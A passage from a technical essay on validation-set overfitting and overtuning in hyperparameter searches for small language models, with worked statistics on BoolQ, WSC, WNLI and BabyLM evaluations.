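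They also used one of the collections to estimate what makes overtuning more likely. This collection contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten tabular tasks with two possible answers. The estimates below come from the coefficients of their statistical models. The last column covers only searches with some overtuning.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning |
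|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| The same, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |

Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five models, each with a different part left out, and averages their scores on the parts left out. Every example then helps to choose the configuration, but this takes five times as much training. Repeating the procedure with new divisions helps further, but five rounds take 25 training runs per configuration.

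Log loss penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Overtuning was slightly more common with log loss than with accuracy, but less than half as large. This doesn't show that choosing a BoolQ model by log loss would improve its accuracy, because each search was scored with the same measure it optimised.

### 480 searches with small language models

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) measured both quantities for language models. Agbaria tested four models on BoolQ and SST-2, the film-review task. Two models had fewer than 5 million weights and two had just over 30 million. Each size had one encoder, which reads the whole text at once as BERT does, and one decoder, which reads from left to right as GPT-2 does.

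Each search ran 30 trials. For each trial, the search method chose a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-3, a batch size from 4 to 64, two to five epochs, and settings for warmup, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Agbaria repeated every combination of task, model and search method 30 times, which gave 480 searches and 14,400 fine-tuning runs.

Both test sets came from the labelled training data. For BoolQ, a third of the 9,427 training examples became the test set and a fifth of the rest became the validation set. Agbaria left the 3,270 official validation questions unused. Using those as the hidden test set would have left 50% more examples for training and validation.

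| | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,027 | 35,919 |
| Validation examples | 1,257 | 8,980 |
| Test examples | 3,143 | 22,450 |
| Meta-overfitting after 30 trials | just under 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Overtuning after 30 trials | 0.28 points | 0.04 points |

Meta-overfitting was still growing at the 30th trial on both tasks, while overtuning had begun to level off.

The BoolQ gap is about as large as selection bias alone would produce. For the best of 30 equally good trials on 1,257 questions, the selection bias formula gives a gap of 0.9 points if two trials disagree on 5.2% of the questions, as RoBERTa's did, and 1.3 points if they disagree on 10%. On the official validation set, which is 2.6 times as large, the 0.9-point gap would shrink to a little under 0.6 points.

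Validation-set size also explains much of the difference between the tasks. SST-2 had about seven times as many validation examples, which by itself would reduce a gap of 0.9 to about 0.34. The rest is probably because the models are more accurate on SST-2 and so disagree less often.

Based on the variance tables in the thesis, the gap in a single BoolQ search had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points around the average for its model and search method. Sampling error in the validation and test questions is enough to cause this much variation, so a single search can easily end with no gap or with a test score above its validation score. The eight BoolQ searches in each repetition shared one data split, so the average gap depends on only 30 splits. Its standard error could be as high as 0.26 points, but meta-overfitting on BoolQ is still clearly above zero.

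### Whether the overtuning on BoolQ is real

The overtuning figure is less certain. It equals about nine test questions, and by definition it can only be zero or positive. Even if all the incumbents in a search were equally accurate, one of the earlier ones would often have the highest test score by luck.

The expected size of this effect depends on how many incumbents the search produces and how often they disagree. In a random search, trial t becomes the new incumbent with probability 1/t, because each of the first t trials is equally likely to be the best. Thirty trials therefore produce an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/30, or about four, incumbents. If four equally good models disagree on 5% to 10% of 3,143 questions, the highest of their test scores will be, on average, 0.3 to 0.4 points above the last model's score. The measured difference was 0.28 points.

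In a real search, later incumbents tend to be better than earlier ones, which should push the measured overtuning below this estimate, so some of the 0.28 may be a true loss. But the experiment doesn't establish that continuing the search reduced accuracy on BoolQ. Meta-overfitting doesn't have this problem, because the test score of a configuration chosen on other questions is equally likely to be too high or too low.

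### Models close to the majority-class score

Always answering "yes" on BoolQ gives about 62% accuracy. According to Agbaria, the best trials reached roughly 65% to 75% with the encoders and 60% to 70% with the decoders. The encoders learned something, but the decoders were at best a few points more accurate than always answering "yes" and at worst no better. RoBERTa-large averaged 85% in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

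With every model except the smaller encoder, the trials also clustered around two accuracies, because some configurations learned nothing. The thousandfold range of learning rates probably contributed to this. Failed runs leave a 30-trial search with fewer real candidates, which reduces both gaps. Weak models that do learn something probably disagree more often than strong ones, which increases the gaps. The two effects may roughly cancel, but the 0.9-point figure may not apply to a model that is good at BoolQ.

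Part of the 0.9 points comes from choosing when to stop training, and the thesis doesn't separate this from the effect of choosing hyperparameters. The program scored each model five times per epoch and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, so each trial's score was the best of 10 to 25. The winner of a search was the best of several hundred checkpoints. Many researchers make both choices, so the total is realistic.

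### Random search and Bayesian optimization

Half of the searches drew their configurations at random. The others used the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a form of Bayesian optimization that compares the settings of earlier good and bad trials and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones. The two methods had similar results at first, but in later trials Bayesian optimization had more meta-overfitting and more overtuning. On BoolQ, the variance tables imply that meta-overfitting was roughly 1.1 points with Bayesian optimization and 0.7 with random search, and that overtuning was about 0.1 points higher with Bayesian optimization.

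Agbaria reports significance tests for these differences but does not rely on them, because the data are too skewed for the method. The tests also treat searches that share a data split as independent. The difference in meta-overfitting is plausible, but the thesis contains no valid test of it.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), distinguish two possible reasons for such a difference. Selection-based overfitting comes from picking the luckiest of many trials. Adaptive overfitting occurs when the search learns from earlier validation scores and starts to propose configurations that suit those particular validation examples. To isolate adaptive overfitting, Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap between validation and test scores over all the configurations proposed at a given point in the search, including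 those that did not beat the best validation score so far. This average should stay near zero with random search, and an upward trend with Bayesian optimization would be evidence of adaptation.

They ran 100 searches of 250 trials with each method on 64 tabular datasets. With Bayesian optimization, the average gap rose significantly on 25 of 29 binary classification datasets, 16 of 19 multiclass datasets, and 3 of 16 regression datasets. On the adult dataset, it grew roughly linearly to 0.8 points by the end.

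At that rate, 30 trials would add only about 0.1 points. The datasets and models are very different from BoolQ and small language models, but adaptation probably explains little of the 0.4-point difference in the thesis. A simpler explanation is that Bayesian optimization spends more of its trials on good configurations. The winner then has to beat more models of nearly equal quality, which takes more luck.

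A search method with a larger gap can still produce a better final model. Schröder and colleagues found that Bayesian optimization outperformed random search on test data despite its greater meta-overfitting. Schneider and colleagues found that it made overtuning slightly more common but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. Agbaria considers the BoolQ result inconsistent with this finding, but Agbaria averaged the loss in points, whereas Schneider and colleagues divided it by the improvement the search achieved. If Bayesian optimization finds larger improvements, it can lose more points but a smaller share of its gain.

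### Why reusing held-out data often does little harm

Evidence from machine-learning competitions suggests that heavy reuse of the same held-out examples need not cause much overfitting. Participants on Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, can submit predictions many times and see their score on one part of the test data. The organisers use a second part only once, to determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the rankings on the two parts in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had adjusted their models to the public scores throughout each competition.

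This is compatible with the RTE results because selection bias shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out examples and grows very slowly with the number of attempts. Suppose any two of 1,000 equally good models disagree on 10% of the questions. With 10,000 held-out examples, the best score would be about 0.7 points too high. On RTE's 277 validation questions, the best of only five such models would be 1.6 points too high. A public leaderboard with thousands of examples can therefore be reused far more than a small benchmark before selection bias becomes large.

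The inflation that Fregonara and colleagues measured when choosing configurations by test score follows the same pattern across datasets, with the number of trials held at 30. It is not the same as meta-overfitting, but the same kind of luck causes it. The averages over eight models per dataset are:

| Dataset | Labelled examples available | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 points |
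| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.3 points |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 points |

Size alone should reduce the 1.8 points on RTE to about 0.4 on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't fully explain the drop to 0.1. The image models were also 92% to 95% accurate, which left fewer images on which their predictions could differ. When the researchers tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 new images, those chosen on the test set did not outperform the others by more than ordinary noise, so the extra 0.1 points had been luck.

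BoolQ has almost as many training examples as CoLA in this table, and its inflation in Agbaria's searches was similar to CoLA's. Inflation of that size is too small to reverse a three-point difference between two methods, but it could account for a half-point gain if one method had far more trials.

A larger validation set may also reduce overfitting less with Bayesian optimization than with random search. On the adult dataset, Schröder and colleagues varied the validation set from 100 to 10,000 examples. With 100 examples, the configurations chosen by Bayesian optimization had 1.1 times the meta-overfitting of those chosen by random search, and with 5,000 they had 3.3 times as much. As the set grows, overfitting from the search adapting to it shrinks more slowly than overfitting from lucky selection. Bayesian optimization still produced the better final model, so this is more a reason to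 distrust its validation score than to avoid the method.

### Attempts to reduce overtuning

The most direct remedies are more validation data and cross-validation, but both are resource-intensive for language models. Researchers have also tried drawing a new split into training and validation data for every trial, so that no configuration can keep benefiting from one lucky set of questions. In the records that Schneider and colleagues analysed, this slightly increased overtuning overall. But in searches with a single validation split scored by ROC AUC, it reduced the odds of overtuning by about a quarter and improved the final choice by 0.6 points. Meta-overfitting rose by 5.5 points in the same searches. The chosen models improved while their validation scores became much less reliable, which is a good reason not to judge a search method by the size of its meta-overfitting.

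Stopping a search early had only a small effect in the same analysis, possibly because it also prevents the search from finding better configurations. Choosing the final configuration on an additional held-out set takes examples away from training and validation, which made the final models worse in an earlier study that Schneider and colleagues describe.

Schröder, Baratchi and colleagues are comparing such remedies on a large scale, again with tabular data. They presented preliminary results in May 2026 at COSEAL (2026), a workshop on automated algorithm selection. Some remedies reduced overtuning where it was strongest, with little data or a single validation split, but could make the chosen model worse where overtuning was weak or absent. BoolQ may be one of these weaker cases, since Agbaria's searches lost at most a few tenths of a point to overtuning.

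## WSC: a validation set of 104 examples

A researcher can set aside thousands of BoolQ questions as a hidden test set, but WSC has only 804 examples in total, fewer than Agbaria used for validation alone on BoolQ. WSC scores also depend heavily on how a researcher turns each example into a question for the model.

### From a pair of sentences to a true-or-false question

The task takes its name from a 1972 example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 that such pairs could test whether a program understands language. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the original design, in which the program sees one sentence from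 each pair, picked at random, and chooses between two nouns. Any clue outside the changed word favors the same noun in both versions, so a program that relies on it does no better than guessing, which scores 50%.

SuperGLUE's version asks about one noun at a time, so a sentence with three candidate nouns can produce one true example and two false ones. This makes the labels uneven. In the official validation set, 66 of the 104 examples have the more common label.

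A model that has learned nothing gives every example almost the same probability of being true. If that probability is slightly above 50%, the model always answers "true", and if it is slightly below, always "false". Its score is therefore either 66/104 = 63.5% or 38/104 = 36.5%, depending on tiny differences in the final weights. On RTE, where the labels are nearly balanced, switching from one constant answer to the other changes the score by only a few points.

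### Scores of 61.5 and 38.5

Results from the 2024 BabyLM Challenge show this clearly. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BABYHGRN*, compared their recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time, with the organisers' two baselines, LTG-BERT and BabyLlama. Charpentier and Samuel (2024), in *GPT or BERT*, entered a model trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. These are the WSC scores after pretraining on 10 million or 100 million words:

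| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| LTG-BERT | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| BabyLlama | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| BabyHGRN, simpler training | 38.5 | 51.6 |
| BabyHGRN | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 69.2 | 75.0 |

The baseline scores for LTG-BERT and BabyLlama add up to 100%, and neither changed when the models were pretrained on ten times as much text. Haller and colleagues give 61.5% as the majority-class score, so LTG-BERT almost certainly gave the more common answer to every question and BabyLlama almost certainly gave the rarer one.

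The organisers made this version of WSC smaller than the official one by removing examples with words that were too rare in the pretraining text (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). The scores show how many examples remained, because each is a whole number of right answers divided by the total. Scores of 61.5% and 38.5% fit 32 and 20 out of 52, but also 24 and 15 out of 39. Of these two totals, only 52 also fits the score of 48.1% (25 right answers). The full set of 104 would fit all three scores too, but its majority-class score would be 63.5%. The other scores also fit 52, except 51.6%, which is probably a misprint for 51.9%.

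With 52 questions, each is worth 1.9 points, and the standard error at 65% accuracy is 6.6 points. This noise can change a model's overall ranking. Haller and colleagues averaged 11 scores and reported 70.7 for BabyHGRN and 69.0 for BabyLlama after training on 100 million words. Without WSC, BabyLlama would have led by 72.0 to 71.3. It would also have led, by 71.1 to 70.7, if it had learned nothing about WSC but happened to give the other answer to every question.

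Both teams also treated WSC differently from the other tasks. Haller and colleagues found their first scores unusually low, so they lowered the learning rate from 5e-5 to 1e-5 and doubled the maximum number of epochs to 20. Charpentier and Samuel expanded their search grid from 36 configurations to 504. If they tried all 504 on WSC and all were equally good, the best score would be about 9 points too high, assuming 10% disagreement. They surely weren't equally good, so the real bias is probably smaller. But GPT-BERT's scores are only four and seven questions above always guessing the same answer, and Charpentier and Samuel warn that results may be too optimistic because BabyLM's validation and test sets are identical.

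An older LTG-BERT result, from the 2023 version of the data, is reported as 61.4 with a standard deviation of 0.0. The zero spread probably means that every trial gave the same answer for every example, rather than that training was very stable.

### Six formats for the same task

The best score on SuperGLUE's WSC test set rose from 64% to 89% when RoBERTa replaced BERT. Liu, Huang and colleagues suspected that much of this gain came from a change in the task's format (*Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, 2020). The BERT baseline answered true or false to whether a pronoun referred to one given noun, while the RoBERTa team had the model choose among all the candidate nouns.

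Liu and colleagues compared these two formats and four others, most of them steps between the two. For each format, they ran 60 trials with RoBERTa-large and 60 with BERT-large. They randomly drew the learning rate (1e-5 to 3e-5), batch size (8 to 64), maximum number of epochs (10, 20 or 40) and seed. The table gives the 75th percentile of validation accuracy, the score that a quarter of the trials equalled or exceeded. Unlike the maximum, it doesn't depend on one lucky trial.

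| Format | RoBERTa | RoBERTa standard deviation | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Combine the vectors of the pronoun and the noun, answer true or false (SuperGLUE baseline) | 65.4 | 4 | 66.3 |
| B. Replace the pronoun with the noun, answer true or false | 63.5 | 5 | 67.3 |
| C. Train as in B, but answer "true" only if the noun scores highest of all candidates | 67.3 | 6 | 72.1 |
| D. As in C, but also train on the other candidates | 78.1 | 8 | 70.2 |
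| E. As in D, with a softmax across the candidates | 82.0 | 7 | 68.3 |
| F. Hide the pronoun and score the candidates with the pretrained word-prediction layer (RoBERTa's method) | 86.5 | 2 | 76.9 |

With format B, RoBERTa's 75th-percentile score equals the majority-class score, so most of those trials showed no measurable learning on the validation set. The 75th percentile with format A is only two correct answers higher.

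The table also helps explain the jump on the leaderboard. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa in format A lowers the score by 0.9 points. Moving BERT from format A to format F raises it by 10.6, and making both changes raises it by 20.2. RoBERTa is clearly better than BERT on this task, but its advantage did not show up in the original format.

Format F also makes RoBERTa much less sensitive to its settings. Its trials used different learning rates, batch sizes and seeds, but their scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points. If two trials disagreed on 10% of the 104 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so there is no sign that the choice of configuration mattered within this range. BERT did not become as stable in format F. Liu and colleagues suggest that BERT learned less during pretraining about which words refer to the same thing, so its word-prediction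 layer was a poorer starting point.

The test results are harder to use. Liu and colleagues combined the five best RoBERTa models for each format. They report a gain of 6 points from format B to format C, but the scores in their table are 67% and 86%, a gain of 19 points. They consider the validation scores more informative anyway, because the test set has only 146 questions.

### Why it helps to compare the candidates

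In the earlier example, "Priya lent her umbrella to Joan because she had left her own at home", suppose a model gives "she means Joan" a 45% probability of being true and "she means Priya" 30%. If it judges each noun separately, it answers "false" to both because both probabilities are below 50%, and it gets Joan wrong. If it compares the two, it chooses Joan and gets both answers right. With comparison, the model only needs to rank the candidates correctly, and it can no longer answer "false" to all of them.

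Comparison also helps during training. Let s_J be the model's score for Joan, the right answer, and s_P its score for Priya. With a softmax over the two candidates, the loss is

loss = ln( 1 + e^−(s_J − s_P) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two candidates' scores, so anything that raises both equally has no effect, including the words that the two versions share and any general tendency to answer "true". The model can lower the loss only by telling the candidates apart. When it trains on separate true-or-false questions, it can also lower the loss by learning how common each label is, which doesn't help it resolve pronouns.

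Format F also reuses the pretrained word-prediction layer, which can already predict which word fits a gap. The other formats add a new output layer that starts with random weights and has at most 554 examples to train on.

However, multiple choice requires a list of candidate nouns, and each SuperGLUE example marks only one. Liu and colleagues found the others with spaCy, a language-processing library. Knowing that one candidate must be right makes the task easier without making the model better at reasoning. Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers either supply the candidates or forbid their use.

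The benefit also varies between datasets. Liu and colleagues repeated the RoBERTa trials on WinoGrande, a larger collection of similar questions written by crowdworkers, where each question has two candidates. Format A reached 65.9% and format F 67.5%, while C, D and E scored between 53% and 54%. Comparing candidates was therefore not enough on its own to raise accuracy. Format F again had a smaller spread than format A, at 3 points compared with 7.

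### WNLI, where validation scores pointed the wrong way

WNLI, the version in GLUE, presents Winograd sentences as an entailment task. The premise is the original sentence, and the hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of the nouns. The umbrella sentence, for example, entails "Joan had left her own at home" but not "Priya had left her own at home."

Suppose that a share s of the validation examples reuse a training sentence with the opposite label. A model that has memorised the training labels gets all of these wrong. If it guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is

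(1 − s) / 2

If s is 60%, the model scores 20%, while a model that has learned nothing scores about 50%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score would then favor the one that had learned the least from its training data. The test set used different sentences, so a low validation score did not predict an equally low test score.

Always guessing the more common label scored 65.1% on the WNLI test set, and according to Kocijan and colleagues, the BERT-based systems of 2018 did no better. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their comparison and submitted the majority class for every question. Other teams did the same, so a WNLI score of 65.1 on the early leaderboard often meant that a team had submitted the majority class without using a model.

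*A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reports that BERT, fine-tuned on two other collections of Winograd-like examples, was the first model to beat this baseline, by 9.6 points. RoBERTa reached 89.0% soon afterwards. Both models used the pretrained word-prediction layer, so these gains also combine better training with a better format.

### Two models five questions apart

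Suppose model A answers 75 of the 104 validation questions correctly and model B answers 70. Their scores are 72.1% and 67.3%, a difference that many papers would report as an improvement.

The exact version of McNemar's test treats each question that only one model gets right as a coin toss, and calculates how often such tosses would produce a split at least this uneven:

| Only A right | Only B right | McNemar statistic | Exact p-value |
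|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the usual statistic exceeds the threshold of 3.84, but that threshold is an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. The exact p-value is above 0.05 in every row, so a lead of five questions is never significant at the 5% level. The smallest lead that can be significant is six, and only if B gets nothing right that A gets wrong. If A and B disagree on ten questions, A has to be right on nine of them, which is a lead of eight.

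The fourth row is the most realistic, because its disagreement rate of 14.4% is close to the 13.8% that Du and Nguyen measured on RTE. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 points in B's favor to 12.0 in A's. A researcher can conclude that B is unlikely to be much better than A, but not that A is better than B. Even this interval may be too narrow, because one misunderstood sentence may account for two or three of the five questions.

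Retraining either model with another seed could also reverse their ranking. A researcher would need about 490 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size between two fixed models with the same disagreement rate.

Critics raised the problem of size early. Kocijan and colleagues quote a 2018 calculation about the older collection of 273 Winograd sentences. If ten classifiers guess at random, the best has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. With 104 questions and balanced labels, that chance rises to nearly four in five. Kocijan and colleagues reply that the challenge was meant to distinguish programs near 50% from people near 95%, and that 100 questions are plenty for this. Their defence is sound for that purpose, but it doesn't cover comparisons between fine-tuned models a few points apart.

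### How recent work treats WSC

Some researchers leave WSC out, as Zhou and colleagues and *Beyond Repetition* did. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, since the other tasks provide far more information per trial.

BabyLM has kept WSC. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to replace the fine-tuning tasks with prompting. The attempt failed because models trained on so little text could not learn from examples in a prompt.

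Entrants often report only the average of the seven fine-tuning tasks, as *Once Upon a Time* (2025) does in its main results. This hides WSC's noise but doesn't remove it. If the current version still has 52 questions, each answer can change the average by 0.27 points. A failed run that gives every question the same answer can change it by 3.3 points, depending on which answer it gives. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a model with two seeds each. Changing the seed moved the average by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Their final version beat the starting model by only 0.1 points with one seed and 0.3 with the other, gains that one more correct answer on WSC could produce.

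Others change the format. Google's T5, which produces all its answers as text, writes out the noun that the pronoun refers to. It had reached 94% on SuperGLUE's test set by the time Liu and colleagues published. These scores can be compared only with others from the same format, so Liu and colleagues ask researchers to state clearly when they don't use the standard one.

Adding questions from a larger collection would reduce the sampling error. WinoGrande has about 1,300 validation questions, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points at 70% accuracy, compared with 4.5 on WSC. But Kocijan and colleagues consider many WinoGrande questions flawed, and more than 90% of a combined set would come from WinoGrande. The combined score would essentially be a WinoGrande score, so it is clearer to report the two separately and give the number of correct answers for WSC.

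## What a peak in a narrow hyperparameter range means

A hyperparameter search sometimes ends with one configuration that scores far above its neighbours. A model might reach 75% on RTE with a learning rate of 3e-5 but only about 70% with 2e-5 or 4e-5. Either that learning rate really works better, or the trial was lucky. BabyLM entries are useful for studying this problem because their developers tune small models on small tasks and often publish the settings they chose.

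### How BabyLM fine-tunes a model

BabyLM entrants pretrain a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words, then run it through the organisers' evaluation software. Some tests need no further training, such as checking whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The organisers also considered testing the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks without further training, but their baseline models scored at or below chance, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first edition. Prompting didn't work either, so these tasks still require fine-tuning.

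For each task, the software starts again from the pretrained model, trains it on that task's examples and scores it after every epoch. In its 2024 instructions, BabyLM suggests a learning rate of 5e-5, a batch size of 64, at most ten epochs, and stopping early after three epochs without improvement. Entrants can also train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The defaults for adapters are a learning rate of 3e-4 and up to 32 epochs, and the software keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. Entrants may change any of these settings and may use different ones for each task.

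### The same questions for tuning and testing

This would be ordinary practice if the final score came from other questions. But Charpentier and Samuel, who developed GPT-BERT for the 2024 edition, warn in a footnote that the pipeline's validation and test sets were identical. Any choice, from the learning rate to the checkpoint, can therefore raise the published score through luck on those questions. Even an entrant who keeps all the defaults may benefit in this way from choosing among several checkpoints.

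The sets were also very small. The RTE scores that BabyLM published for its 2024 baselines are all consistent with a set of 139 questions, as are GPT-BERT's. All but one of the WSC scores are consistent with a set of 52. These sizes are half of the official validation sets of 277 and 104, with the first rounded up. Removing examples with rare words would be unlikely to leave exactly half of both sets, so the organisers probably split the official data in two. The other half could have served as a separate validation set, but according to Charpentier and Samuel, the pipeline used the same examples for validation and testing.

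An entrant can benefit from even a small search. Fregonara and colleagues measured how often choosing a configuration on the test questions gives a higher test score than choosing it on validation questions. On RTE, MRPC and CoLA, three random configurations were enough for a detectable advantage with every model they tried. Their measure counts ties as half a win, and the validation choice can never have the higher test score, so the measure shows how soon the advantage appears but not how large it is. If pairs of models disagree on 10% of 139 RTE questions, the best of 36 equally good configurations would score about 4.0 points too high on those questions, according to the selection bias formula.

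Later editions of BabyLM made many changes but apparently did not introduce separate validation and test data. The call for papers *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) announced new evaluation software and hidden tasks to control overfitting to the public ones. Charpentier and colleagues report that the organisers also capped each fine-tuning dataset at 10,000 training examples and dropped tasks whose scores closely tracked those of another task. They do not list separate validation and test data among the changes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) does not list them among the changes for 2026 either, and the 2026 software builds on the 2025 version.

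The hidden tasks don't solve this problem. None of the three that the organisers revealed two weeks before the 2025 deadline involves fine-tuning, and neither does the hidden English task in 2026, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*. These tasks can expose a pretraining method that works only on the public tests, but not a lucky choice of learning rate for RTE. It is safest to treat BabyLM scores on RTE, BoolQ and WSC as validation scores unless the entrants describe a separate test set.

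### Why an isolated peak is probably noise

True accuracy usually changes gradually with a setting such as the learning rate. A rate of 2.2e-5 moves the weights only slightly further per update than 2e-5, so the two should perform about equally well when averaged over many seeds. Summers and Dinneen's experiment with a tiny change to one weight suggests that any small early difference can change the final model as much as a new seed does, so even neighbouring configurations have largely separate luck in a single trial. If one of them scores far above the others, luck is a more likely explanation than higher true accuracy.

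Fregonara and colleagues come close to this argument with a condition for when tuning on a validation set works. Let A be a configuration's true accuracy, and let B be the amount by which its score on a particular set of questions differs from A by chance. For two configurations a and b, the condition is

|A(a) − A(b)| > max( |B_val(a) − B_val(b)|, |B_test(a) − B_test(b)| )

When this holds, the better configuration scores higher on both the validation and test sets. It holds easily when a good learning rate is compared with one so low that the model barely learns. For two neighbouring rates, the left side is close to zero, and on a small dataset the right side is usually larger. The search may still pick the better neighbour, but only if chance favours it or is too small to change the ranking. A search on RTE can therefore find a good range of learning rates much more reliably than the best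 value within it.

It is possible to estimate how much of a peak is real. Let m be the average accuracy of the neighbouring configurations and y the score at the peak. Suppose that a configuration's true accuracy typically differs from its neighbours' average by τ, and that the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of σ. There are then two estimates of the true accuracy at the peak: m, with an error of about τ, and y, with an error of about σ. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives

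best estimate = m + (y − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the peak that is probably real. If the configurations are all equally good, τ is zero and the whole peak is luck. If τ and σ are equal, half of the peak is probably real.

Suppose the neighbours average 70% and the peak is 75%. For RTE, a reasonable σ is 2.5 points, the spread between seeds in Zhang and colleagues' trials with the corrected optimizer. For BoolQ, a σ of 0.6 points includes 0.4 points of luck in the questions plus some real variation between seeds. For WSC, 4 points is only a rough value, because the spread in Liu, Huang and colleagues' RoBERTa trials ranged from 2 to 8 points depending on the format.

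| Task | Noise in one score (σ) | Best estimate if τ = 1 | Best estimate if τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.6 | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| RTE | 2.5 | 70.7% | 73.0% |
| WSC | 4 | 70.3% | 71.8% |

If τ = 1, probably only 0.7 of the five points on RTE are real, compared with 3.7 on BoolQ. A five-point peak is not unusual on RTE, where noise alone would put the best of 20 equally good configurations 4.7 points above their average. On BoolQ the best would lead by only 1.1 points, so a five-point peak there needs another explanation. It would also cast doubt on the assumption that τ = 1, because the configuration's true accuracy would have to differ from its neighbours' by almost four times the typical amount.

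The RTE estimate depends heavily on τ, so a researcher should try to measure τ. The spread between single trials at different settings includes real differences and noise, while the spread between seeds at one setting includes only noise. If the first is 2.7 points and the second is 2.5, then τ is about √(2.7² − 2.5²), or 1.0. Measuring both spreads well takes many trials, so in practice τ will often be little more than a guess.

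The formula also treats m as known exactly. If m comes from single trials at two neighbouring settings, those trials may have been unlucky. Their average has a variance of σ²/2, which must be added to τ² in both places in the formula. The RTE estimate for τ = 1 then rises from 70.7% to 72.0%, because poorly measured neighbours are weaker evidence against a peak.

### Real peaks and misleading plateaus

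A higher learning rate may improve accuracy until training starts to fail, so the best value can be just below a much worse one. RoBERTa-large on RTE may be an example. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, its average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 69.6% when the learning rate rose from 1e-5 to 2e-5. If a researcher doubled the learning rate with each trial, 1e-5 could look like an isolated peak even though its advantage over 2e-5 was real.

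The signs of this case are a sharp drop in score on one side only and a flat training loss in the bad runs on that side. A researcher should leave those runs out of m, because the formula assumes roughly normal noise and would otherwise shrink a real advantage. Even then, a setting so close to failure is risky, because a change in the software can be enough to make training fail. The missing bias correction in Adam did this by raising the effective learning rate. A slightly lower rate will usually lose little accuracy and fail less often.

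The spacing of the values searched also matters. Charpentier and Samuel tried learning rates of 3e-5, 5e-5, 1e-4 and 2e-4, so some neighbouring values differed by a factor of two. True accuracy could easily change by several points between two such values. A peak in a grid like this may be quite wide, and a researcher would have to test values in between to find out.

A wide plateau of good scores is more reassuring than a peak, but it doesn't rule out overfitting. Every configuration on the plateau is scored on the same questions, so unusually easy or hard questions shift all the scores together. On BabyLM's 139 RTE questions, this shared error has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points when accuracy is 65% and two configurations disagree on 10% of the questions. Trying more settings doesn't reduce it. Overfitting can also happen when a search is restricted to sensible settings. Random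 search in Liu and Wang's smallest search space found an RTE model that scored higher than the recommended grid on the validation set but lower on the test set.

A model that has learned nothing can also produce stable scores, as LTG-BERT did with its unchanging 61.5% on WSC. A researcher who varied its learning rate might have found the same score at every setting.

### New seeds and neighbouring values

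The first check is to retrain the peak configuration with new seeds. The new average should exclude the original score, because the search picked that score for being high. On RTE, the average of five new trials would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish a true accuracy of 75% from one near 70.7%, at least on the same questions.

Tastet and Timiryasov (2024), in *BabyLlama-2*, describe a peak that did not replicate. Their model has 345 million weights and learned partly by imitating two teacher models of the same size. To check that the teachers had good settings, they pretrained 265 more models in an automated search. Some clearly beat the original teachers. But when they retrained these models with the same settings and different starting weights, the new versions did significantly worse than the first versions, so they went back to the original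 teachers.

Luck in scoring was probably not the main cause. The search ranked models by their loss on half a million words of validation text, and this loss predicted the loss on a separate test text almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). That figure includes many poor runs, which make a high correlation easier to reach, so it is weaker evidence about differences among the best models. Still, the winners seem to have been good models whose settings did not reliably produce good models.

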